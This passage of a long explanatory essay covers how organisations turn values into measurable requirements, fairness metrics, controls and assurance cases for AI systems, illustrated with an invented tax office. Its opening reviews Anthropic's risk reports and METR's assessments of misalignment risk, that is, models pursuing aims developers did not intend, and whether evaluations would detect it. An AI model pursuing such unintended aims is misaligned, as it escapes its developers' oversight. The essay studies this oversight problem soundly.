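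Anthropic can change its own limits, and it had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revisions are sensible when knowledge changes this fast, but outsiders can't rely much on limits that the company can revise at any time.

### METR's review of the low-risk claim

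The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader cannot compare "low" with a limit such as 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely express limits in words alone.

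In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk could stop being low as soon as more capable models arrive.

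The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated AI research, though METR agreed with the rating based on other evidence.

METR had far more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public cannot fully check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted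 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

Access matters because a risk rating depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors over the 11 months ending in April 2026. A reviewer who saw only a company's description of its safeguards could easily miss a gap like this unless the company disclosed it.

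METR can check whether a risk is as low as Anthropic thinks, but even a perfect review would not show whether that is low enough, because that depends on what people are willing to accept.

### What the public says it would accept

Few surveys have included direct questions about how much AI risk is acceptable. One exception is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, conducted with 933 Australians in 2025. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) gives the main results and paraphrases the questions.

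| Question, as Noetel paraphrases it | Result | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation? | 94% expect it to | What people would give up for this |
| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not | Whether the other half would accept 2% or 10% |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would | Whether people considered what they might lose by waiting |
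| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority would | The same |

The answers are less consistent than they appear. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. If 94% of people literally wanted AI to meet aviation's standard, nearly everyone should have refused a 1% risk, which is 300,000 times higher, but only half did. Some may have thought the benefits worth the danger, and others may have used "aviation standards" to mean only that AI should be very safe. As with ratings of values, people demand more when the question doesn't mention a trade-off.

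Noetel argues that even the lowest expert estimate of catastrophic risk, about 2% by 2100, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The survey supports a narrower claim, that about half of Australians would refuse such a risk even for enormous benefits. His headline figure, 4,000 times the roughly 150 deaths a year on commercial flights, comes to 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly the five airliner crashes a day he asks readers to imagine. This appears to be an average that spreads a small chance of a vast disaster over many years. People might reasonably fear such a disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over time, since nobody could recover from the worst cases.

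Expert estimates can be much higher than 2%. UQ News (2026) reports a study in which experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of 24 categories of AI risk, even if developers and governments adopted practical safeguards over the next five years. Neil Thompson of MIT commented that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. If the estimates are even roughly right, these risks exceed the public's limit whether it is 1% or 0.1%.

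American pollsters tend to ask about safeguards instead of levels of risk. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These results are evidence of support for regulation, but they don't show what failure rate voters would accept for an off switch.

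These surveys are reason enough to ask any company that accepts a risk of 1% or more on whose behalf it does so, but they can't justify a particular limit. Nor can Australians accept a global risk for everyone else. A better survey would give random groups different odds, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and one in a million, and state the cost of reducing each risk. If the share of people who refused the risk barely changed between groups, they would probably be objecting to catastrophe in general, and a regulator could not use their answers to set a limit.

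## Turning values into measurable requirements

A limit on risk is only useful if someone can check whether a system stays within it. Nobody could check "treat filers equally", so the invented tax office has to turn that value into a measurable requirement. The office could still choose a clear requirement that measures the wrong thing.

### The value hierarchy

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a tool for this step in a 2013 paper. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes his "value hierarchy" as a systematic way for engineers to make values specific. Values are at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is an instruction to do or avoid something for the sake of a value, and a requirement states what following the norm means for a particular design. In one of van de Poel's examples, housing for chickens, the value of animal welfare might lead to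 the norm that hens should have enough room, and then to the requirement of a minimum floor area per hen.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* applies the method to autonomy. One norm is to choose the option that supports users' autonomy, and another is not to steer their decisions. The suggested requirements include always showing users their options and listing the pros and cons of each.

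In the tax office, a hierarchy for equal treatment between employees and self-employed people might look like this:

| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Equal treatment |
| Norm | How a filer earns her living should make little difference to her chance of a needless audit |
| Requirement | The office audits accurate self-employed filers at no more than 1.25 times the rate for accurate employees |

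Each link should pass two tests. One is whether meeting the lower item would serve the higher one. This requirement may fail this one, because the office could meet it by giving employees more needless audits, which would help nobody. A companion requirement would prevent the worst of this by capping each group's rate at 10%, which is every filer's chance of an audit under random selection.

The other test is whether the lower item suits the context. This requirement fits cases where being selected is a burden. If the office used the same model to decide whom to offer free help with the tax form, being selected would be a benefit. The office should then worry more about the people it had overlooked, and equal treatment would need a different requirement.

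In slides published by KNVI, van de Poel separates conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it precise enough to guide action in a given context. These steps require different knowledge. A philosopher could define equal treatment without knowing anything about tax, but might need an experienced auditor to point out that self-employed people make more mistakes because no employer reports their income.

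IoF2020 notes that people translate each layer of the hierarchy into the next rather than deduce it. Nobody could derive 1.25 from the word "equal", and an office that preferred 1.1 or 1.5 could draw the same diagram. Critics can use the hierarchy to see exactly where they disagree. For example, a filer might accept the value and the norm but think the limit too loose.

### Value requirements in IEEE 7000

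The engineers' association IEEE published a standard procedure for this work, IEEE 7000, in 2021. International standards bodies then adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Spiekermann and Winkler, who both helped write the standard, explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022).

A team first groups what stakeholders say under core values, such as privacy. The team then lists the "value qualities" of each core value, the particular ways a system could support or undermine that value. People worried about a voice assistant, for example, might object to the company recording them without permission or selling their recordings. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team adds missing qualities from the law and philosophy.

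The team then translates each quality into one or more technical or organisational ethical value requirements. For informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest requiring that users can agree easily and that the information is instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople. This is much better than NIST's "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", but two testers could still disagree about whether laypeople can understand the information. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend testable thresholds where possible. The invented office could require that, after reading its privacy notice, at least 90% of a random sample of filers can name the records its model uses.

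Organisational requirements matter because software often depends on people. Spiekermann and Winkler describe an app that lets older customers in a clothes shop call for help, which is useless if the shop employs too few staff to answer. A tax office's promise to decide appeals within 30 days would also depend on how many people it hired.

For each requirement, the team lists threats that could prevent the system from meeting it, and then designs controls against them. For high-risk systems, it also estimates the likelihood and damage of each threat and records the residual risk. It documents the whole chain in a "value register", using linked numbers. Part of the invented office's register might read:

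| Number | Type of entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Equal treatment |
| 1.1 | Value quality | A filer's way of earning a living makes little difference to her chance of a needless audit |
| 1.1.1 | Value requirement | The rate for accurate self-employed filers is at most 1.25 times the rate for accurate employees |
| 1.1.1.1 | Threat | The model learns from past audits, which concentrated on people with cash income |

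The register adds a lasting record to van de Poel's hierarchy. Five years later, an engineer who wanted to remove an inconvenient control could trace it back to equal treatment before deciding. An outsider could also see if a core value had no requirements under it.

The procedure still leaves the hardest judgements to people. When students analysed a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, they found 54 ways its platform could harm values and 63 values it could promote. No company could give all of these equal attention, so executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that following the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people who use it. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, so the tax office would still have to find its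 own measure of equal treatment after completing every step.

IEEE 7000 works best when a team knows how people will use its product. ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that it may be less usable for products such as a generic camera system, and the same is presumably true of a general-purpose language model.

### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, a mostly German team of researchers, pays more attention to evidence. It has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Each value has criteria that define when a system fulfils or violates it. People usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators, which are signs that it does. Observables are the possible findings for each indicator, ranked from best to worst.

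One criterion for transparency is that the developer discloses where its data came from. An indicator is whether anyone has documented the data's origin. The observables range from complete logs of all training and operating data to no logs. The model therefore allows for degrees of success, whereas a requirement is usually either met or not.

The group accepts that nobody can deduce one level from another, and gives the example of a lake where less phosphate makes the water better to drink but worse for the fish. The same phosphate reading is therefore good or bad depending on the criterion. Audit figures can be just as ambiguous. Suppose self-employed people make up 20% of the invented office's filers, 40% of those it audits and 40% of those with seriously wrong returns. The audits look unfair if every group should face the same audit rate, but fair if each group's share of audits should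 match its share of seriously wrong returns.

To help buyers compare products, the group proposes a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a grade from A to G for each value. It recommends that a system meet a minimum on every indicator to earn a given grade, because averaging the indicators would let good paperwork offset uncorrected bias. This rule seems right, although the group concedes that it gives a company little reason to improve one indicator while another holds the grade down. The group also expects long negotiations with stakeholders over where to set the minimums.

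### Why a metric can fail

All three methods end in something measurable, but values can't be measured directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies an idea from the social sciences to this problem. Researchers can't directly observe a person's socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, so they infer them from things such as income or pupils' test scores. A metric therefore rests on an assumption, which can be false, that something observable tracks something unobservable.

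Some American healthcare providers, for example, run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions, and use software to find those with the greatest needs. The software predicted treatment costs as a seemingly reasonable substitute for need, but cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because the mistake was to treat cost as need.

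Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, from validity, which is whether it measures what people claim it measures. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, so the score was unreliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models used as judges. A measure can also be reliable but invalid. For example, if the tax office had a model grade its letters for clarity, the model might give a confusing letter the same high mark every time.

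Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of validity, which can be used to test for a bad proxy. Suppose the hypothetical office measures equal treatment by complaints per 100 audits in each group, because it already counts complaints.

| Test | Question to ask | What the office might find |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the result stable when nothing relevant has changed? | Complaints double when the form goes online |
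| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since people who feel badly treated often complain |
| Content validity | Does it cover all of the value and nothing else? | It misses filers who don't know that the model singled them out |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that have already proved sound? | Interviews reveal unfair treatment in groups that rarely complain |
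| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else instead? | Complaints rise with income, because advisers write them |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Groups that complain more do not win more appeals |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe? | Foster carers do not stand out, despite their 50% chance of a needless audit |
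| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Managers make the complaint form harder to find |

Complaints pass the plausibility test but fail the others, so plausibility alone is not enough. The test of agreement with other measures also needs care. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two scores based on arrest records will probably agree with each other even if arrests are a poor guide to who commits crimes. Similarly, if the office found that complaints matched angry phone calls, it might learn only that the same people made both.

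Validity is a matter of degree, so no single test will settle whether a metric is valid. An office could guard against wishful thinking by writing down, before it collects data, which results would make it abandon the metric.

### Values that resist measurement

Some values have no good metric. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the usual statistical measures of fairness leave out justice and could capture at most one or two of four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity. Dignity is probably even harder to measure. If the invented office made up a dignity score from 1 to 10, its staff would soon be trying to raise the score, whether or not it measured dignity.

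The office can still set requirements for conduct. For example, it could require an auditor to tell the filer which entry prompted the audit and listen to her explanation before asking for more documents. Anyone with the case file could check whether the auditor did so. The office could also ask a few people who have been audited to read a sample of files and explain which ones they found degrading. It should keep their reasons and disagreements instead of averaging them. If it can't do this either, it should list the value as unmeasured, as NIST recommends for risks, so that the value stays in the register.

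The drawback of process requirements is that staff can follow a procedure without achieving its purpose. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that relying purely on process invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially by large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group combines requirements for how an organisation works with requirements for the system itself, which seems the best available protection.

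Even a good metric may require knowing who belongs to a group that is hard to identify. Jacobs and Wallach think people should ideally report their own race or gender, because inferring it from other data is likely to cause harm, however carefully it is done. The tax office can identify self-employed filers more easily because they state their self-employment on their returns.

### How an even-handed model burdens one group

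Suppose 8,000 of the invented office's 10,000 returns come from employees (group A) and 2,000 from self-employed people (group B). In group A, 3% of returns are seriously wrong, and in group B, 8% are. The office tests a new model that flags 60% of the seriously wrong returns in each group. In each group, 24% of the returns it flags are seriously wrong. The office would audit every flagged return.

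| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All returns | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Seriously wrong returns | 240 | 160 |
| Accurate returns | 7,760 | 1,840 |
| Wrong returns that the model flags | 144 | 96 |
| All returns that the model flags | 600 | 400 |
| Accurate returns that the model flags | 456 | 304 |
| Accurate filers who face an audit | 5.9% | 16.5% |

The model is equally good at finding errors in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. Yet an accurate filer in group B is 2.8 times as likely to face an audit as one in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that explains why:

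FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate (FPR) here is the share of accurate filers whom the office audits. The base rate (p) is the share of the group's returns that are seriously wrong. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged returns that are wrong, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong returns that the model flags.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N filers, pN returns are wrong, and the model flags TPR × pN of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. The number of needless audits is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of accurate filers, (1 − p)N, gives the equation. For the two groups:

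FPR in A = 0.03/0.97 × 0.76/0.24 × 0.60 = 0.059

FPR in B = 0.08/0.92 × 0.76/0.24 × 0.60 = 0.165

Only the first fraction differs between the groups, and it is 2.8 times as large in B. With a better model, the office would audit far fewer accurate filers, but the ratio would stay the same. For example, if the model found 90% of wrong returns and half of its flags were correct, the office would audit 2.8% of accurate filers in A and 7.8% in B. As long as the other two terms are equal across groups, the gap disappears only if the model never flags an accurate return.

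### The choice between fairness measures

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce unequal errors of one kind or another.

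Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides were disagreeing about values but debated in mathematical terms, so the people most affected could hardly join in. If ratings are equally accurate, a rating means the same thing whoever receives it, while equal error rates mean that neither group suffers more from the program's mistakes.

When base rates differ, an organisation can equalise any two of the other three quantities in the equation, but not all three. The table applies Chouldechova's options to the invented office.

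| What the office equalises | Accurate filers audited (A, B) | Wrong returns found (A, B) | Flags that are correct (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found and accuracy of flags | 5.9%, 16.5% | 60%, 60% | 24%, 24% |
| Needless audits and accuracy of flags | 5.9%, 5.9% | 60%, 21% | 24%, 24% |
| Needless audits and errors found | 7.9%, 7.9% | 60%, 60% | 19%, 40% |

The middle option would miss nearly four-fifths of group B's wrong returns. Chouldechova estimates that the same approach would have made COMPAS miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thinks the last option may be preferable, at least in some cases. But it requires a model that is much better at telling wrong returns from accurate ones in group B, and the arithmetic doesn't show that anyone can build one.

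Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each case a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 24% of the returns with a score of 24% are wrong. The second is that wrong returns have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that accurate returns do too. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or both groups have the same base rate.

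Suppose wrong returns have the same average score, x, in both groups, and accurate returns have the same average score, y. If scores are also calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0).

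Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires something close to one of these two cases. Their result also applies to human decision-makers, so the office could not avoid the conflict by replacing the model with experienced auditors.

People who write fairness requirements can easily overlook such conflicts. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's sample table for justice, the top mark for checking training data requires "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities". In the tax office, demographic parity would mean auditing the same share of each group, while equal odds would mean that both groups had the same rate of needless audits and the same rate of errors found. With the rates in the last row of the table above, the office would audit 9.5% of group A and 12.1% of group B, so it would fail demographic parity. The office could satisfy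 both only by flagging wrong and accurate returns at the same rate, which is no better than picking returns at random. The group does describe its tables as work in progress.

For the invented office, the rate of needless audits seems the best measure of equal treatment, because it captures the burden on people who have done nothing wrong. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason for doubt is that a group's rate depends on who else belongs to it. If another 1,840 self-employed people with simple, accurate returns moved to the area and the model flagged none of them, group B's rate would halve to 8.3%, even though the model would treat the original 1,840 accurate filers exactly as before.

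This is a real weakness, and the office should also compare filers with similar returns, such as employees and self-employed people whose affairs are equally simple. But the measure is still useful. A rate of 16.5% means that 304 people in group B face a needless audit, and they deserve an explanation of why their group bears so much more of the burden.

### If the base rates are wrong

The calculation assumes that the office knows how many returns in each group are wrong, but the 8% figure may only reflect where auditors have looked. Suppose the true rate were 4% in both groups, and the office had audited 400 random returns in each. It would have found about 16 wrong returns in each group. If it recorded every unaudited return as accurate, 0.2% of group A's returns and 0.8% of group B's would appear wrong. A model trained on those records would rate self-employed people as four times as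 likely to make serious errors.

Chouldechova raises the same problem about her own data. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records include only people the police caught. In the figures she cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a fairness test based on those records may be misleading.

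If the true base rates were equal, the mathematical conflict would disappear, and the office should correct its data before arguing about fairness measures. To find out, it could audit 100 random returns from each group every year. If the true rates were 3% for group A and 8% for group B, its estimates after four years would usually be within two percentage points for group A and three for group B, which is close enough to show a real difference. Two groups are unlikely to have exactly the same rate, so some conflict would probably remain, though it would be mild if the difference were small.

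The choice of measure also affects how much a mistaken base rate matters. Suppose 3.5% of returns in group A and 6% in group B are actually wrong, and the audit results are otherwise the same. The model would then find 51% of the wrong returns in A and 80% in B, not 60% in each. But the rates of needless audits would hardly change, at 5.9% and 16.2%, because most returns are accurate either way. Their ratio would be 2.7 instead of 2.8. Even if the office is unsure of the base rates, it can therefore be fairly confident that the model treats accurate filers unequally.

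The audits themselves are a greater concern. If auditors are quicker to find fault with a street trader's cash records than with an employee's payslips, they will record some accurate returns in group B as wrong, and the true number of needless audits will be higher than 304. A second auditor could check for this by reviewing a random sample of cases without seeing the first auditor's conclusion.

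### The finished requirement

The office can now write its requirement in full.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of accurate filers whom the office audits because the model flagged them, calculated separately for employees (A) and self-employed people (B) |
| Limit | Over each tax year, the rate in B is no more than 1.25 times the rate in A |
| Data | Employment status from the return; the result of every audit, with a random sample reviewed by a second auditor; the number of accurate filers in each group, estimated from random audits |
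| Owner | The head of audit selection, who signs the yearly figures |
| Reason | Equal treatment: an accurate filer should not face a much higher chance of an audit because other people who earn their living as she does make more mistakes |

The limit is a judgement. Suppose officials and a panel of filers rejected the looser limit of 1.5 that the office had considered for income groups, and agreed on 1.25 before anyone tested the model. A later manager who didn't have the reason in the last row might think the number was arbitrary and relax it. And if no owner were named, everyone could assume somebody else was checking.

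The model's ratio is 2.8, so it fails. It also breaks the companion requirement, since 16.5% is above 10%. If the rate in A stayed the same, the office would have to cut needless audits in B from 304 to 135.

The office might do better to use a stricter cutoff for group B and a looser one for group A. Suppose this led to 750 audits in A that found 155 wrong returns, and 250 in B that found 75. The office would then audit 7.7% of accurate filers in A and 9.5% in B, a ratio of 1.24, and would find 230 wrong returns instead of 240. But it would sometimes audit an employee and not a self-employed person with the same score. Some filers would call that unequal treatment too, so the choice depends on how the office weighs the two complaints.

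## Turning requirements into controls

A requirement affects what an organisation does only if someone has to check whether it is met and act on the result, and controls provide for both. In the hypothetical tax office, a filter on bank records would prevent a breach of a requirement, a yearly count of needless audits would detect one, and an appeal would correct one. NIST also lists directive controls, which tell staff what to do, deterrent controls, which discourage them from breaking a rule, and compensating controls, which substitute for a better measure that isn't available.

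### Controls before and during use

The first control is deciding whether to build the system at all. In NIST's framework, an organisation makes this decision after studying the system's setting and likely effects. In the invented office, the chief executive would make it, using the interviews with filers and an estimate of what a clearer tax form could achieve without a model. If the office has already signed a contract with a supplier, the decision will probably be a formality. The chief executive should also consider whether the office has the resources to act on the model's output and run the other controls. FedScoop reports that an official at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thought a model for flagging returns might be shelved because "the program may no longer have staff to conduct the audits".

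Before release, people who did not build the model should test it against a pass mark they set in advance. They need returns from random audits, because past audits of suspicious returns are poor evidence about ordinary filers. Suppose the office has 200 such returns from self-employed people (group B), of which 184 are accurate, and has capped needless audits at 10% of accurate filers in each group, or 18 of the 184. If a model could pass with up to 18 needless audits, one with a true rate of 12% would pass by luck about one time in five. If the limit were 11, the office could be fairly confident that a passing model's true rate was below 10%, but it would reject most models with a true rate of 8%. Developers can also defeat the test by trying repeated versions on the same returns, so the office should hold some returns back.

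Engineers can build some limits into the software, so that nobody has to remember to apply them. If the invented office's software passed on at most 180 group B returns a year, no more than 9.8% of the group's 1,840 accurate filers could face a needless audit, even if every flag were wrong. A limit can still fail if it restricts the wrong thing. The IRS selects returns without information about race, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

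The next control is human review, in which an auditor at the tax office would read each flagged return and the model's reasons before opening a case. This works only if the auditor has time to disagree. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter et al., 2023) examines Dora, an AI system that telephones NHS patients in Britain, for example after cataract surgery. Dora can call 80 patients at once, so no clinician can step into every conversation, but clinicians may still be blamed if something goes wrong. Reviewers can also bring back a bias that engineers have removed. If auditors dismissed half of the mistaken flags in group A (employees) and none in group B, the ratio between the groups' needless audits would double without any change to the model. The office could check for this by slipping returns it knows to be accurate into the auditors' pile and counting how many they dismiss in each group.

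Notice and appeal let the affected person act. The office would tell a filer that a model had selected her return for audit and which entry prompted it, and someone outside the selection team would hear her objection. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm that show what an appeal should achieve. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention stops it from happening. If the office only closed the case, the filer would get recourse, but the mistaken suspicion might stay in the data that trains next year's model. Appeals also fail people who never learn they can appeal, or who can't afford an adviser to write their appeal.

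### Why monitoring needs random audits

Once the model is in use, an analyst outside the selection team should check each year that it still meets the requirement. The model's own records are not enough for this check. Auditors found that 304 of the returns were accurate in the version that flagged 400 returns in group B, but the office does not know for certain how many of the 1,600 returns it did not audit were accurate. If all of them were, 304 of 1,904 accurate filers would have faced a needless audit, or 16%. If a quarter of them were wrong, the figure would be 304 of 1,504, or 20%.

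The office can fill this gap by choosing some audits at random. In 200 random audits of group B, it would find about 184 accurate returns and could see how many of them the model had flagged. If the answer were 16.5%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be:

1.96 × √(0.165 × 0.835 / 184) = 0.054

The true rate would therefore probably lie within 5.4 percentage points of the measured rate, between about 11% and 22%. That is precise enough to show that this model exceeds the 10% cap, but not to distinguish a rate of 9% from one of 12%.

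If the office audits every flagged return, it can estimate the rate more precisely by combining those audits with the random ones. It has already counted 304 needless audits, so it needs the random audits only to estimate the number of accurate filers. A sample of 200 would put that number between about 1,765 and 1,915, and the rate between 15.9% and 17.2%. Before release, the office has no count of needless audits and must rely on the rougher estimate.

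Doing 100 random audits in each group every year would take up a fifth of the office's capacity and find about 11 serious errors. The version of the model with separate cutoffs is right about 23% of the time, so using it to choose those 200 audits could find up to 46. Random audits would also burden the groups unequally, even though they are meant to check for equal treatment. A self-employed filer would have a 5% chance of a random audit and an employee 1.25%, because group B is only a quarter of the size of group A.

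The filers who bear this burden should help decide how large it is. The office could seek agreement on the number of random audits from both its panel of filers and whoever answers to the public for the lost revenue, and report the self-employed panel members' views separately. It could also compensate the people it audits, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) recommends for Americans whose random audits don't change their tax. After a 1995 hearing on the burden of such audits, a committee of the House of Representatives proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000, but the proposal failed, and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits instead. Without them, it could not update the formulas it used to select other returns. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, this probably led to more audits of compliant people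 and less revenue. The IRS restarted random audits about a decade later. Compensating people might have cost everyone less than stopping the audits.

Better sampling can reduce the cost too. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS data to compare ways of choosing audits. Selecting only the returns with the highest predicted adjustments badly biased the estimates of misreporting in the whole population. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias, but didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. The paper's own method does guarantee one. It picks returns at random, with known probabilities that are higher for riskier returns. The office then weights each result by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a return with a 2% chance of an audit stands for 50 returns. In the paper's tests, this method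 recovered about as much money as the others, but its population estimates varied more.

Random audits can also show whether a different selection rule would be fairer. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* explains how Elzayn and colleagues used random audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. If the IRS had ranked these returns by how much tax people had actually underreported, it would have selected Black taxpayers at a lower rate than others. However, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the IRS raises its estimate of individuals' underreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to allow for what examiners miss in these audits. An "accurate" return is therefore one in which an auditor found nothing seriously wrong, and some of the 304 needless audits may have been justified.

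### When to stop using a system

Monitoring achieves little unless a bad result leads to action. Under NIST's framework, organisations assign responsibility for switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and plan how to retire it safely. In the invented office, the head of audit selection owns the requirement, but her superiors may judge her by the revenue she recovers, so someone else, such as the head of internal audit, should have the power to suspend the model. The office also needs another way to choose returns, such as random selection, or it will find reasons to keep the model running.

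The office can now complete a row of its risk register, the list of risks it manages. The row is set out vertically here.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Equal treatment |
| Harm | Accurate self-employed filers face needless audits more often than accurate employees |
| Requirement | Keep the two groups' rates of needless audits close together and low |
| Test | Before release, run the model on returns from past random audits; each year, divide each group's needless audits by its estimated number of accurate filers |
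| Limit | The rate in group B is at most 1.25 times the rate in group A, and neither rate exceeds 10% |
| Control | Separate cutoffs; at most 180 flagged returns a year from group B; 100 random audits a year in each group |
| Owner | Head of audit selection |
| Action on breach | The head of internal audit suspends the model within five working days; the office selects returns at random until a new version passes; it informs and compensates the filers affected |
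| Review date | 31 January 2028, or before any change of model, data or use |

### Assurance cases

A register sets out what the office will do, but an outsider may still ask why that is enough. The office can answer with an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims, links each one to evidence and states the assumptions. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety, and Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

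*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to ethics. The main claim a team argues for is that using its system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. To support this claim, the team lists who benefits from the system, who bears the residual risk and whose autonomy it restricts, and then argues that the distribution is fair. Considering all three together matters because a system could pass separate tests of benefit and safety even if one group got the benefits and another bore the risks.

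In the invented office, the main claim might be that an accurate self-employed filer could not reasonably reject the use of the model. The case might include these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a critic might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Her chance of a needless audit is at most 1.25 times an employee's | Yearly figures for each group | Are there enough random audits to know? |
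| She benefits from the tax that the model recovers | Revenue compared with random selection | Would a clearer tax form recover as much? |
| She can have a mistaken audit stopped quickly | Time taken and results of appeals | What about filers who don't know how to appeal? |

Kaas and colleagues were the first to apply this approach to a real system, in four workshops on Dora. They concluded that Dora's developer and the health service had considered the risks to patients more thoroughly than the risks to clinicians, who had little chance to refuse the system and could be held responsible for its mistakes. A conventional safety review might well have missed this because it would have focused on patients. But the participants were the paper's authors, who included employees of Dora's developer. The results were interim, and they planned further workshops with a wider range of stakeholders.

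An organisation that writes its own case has a reason to make it persuasive. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a case merely rubber-stamps a decision. They criticise developers of advanced AI for writing cases mainly to justify release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. A case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Porter and colleagues see a similar danger in their own method, where the discussion of fairness could become "a forum to prioritise dominant interests". They recommend including the most vulnerable groups and an independent party, such as an ethicist.

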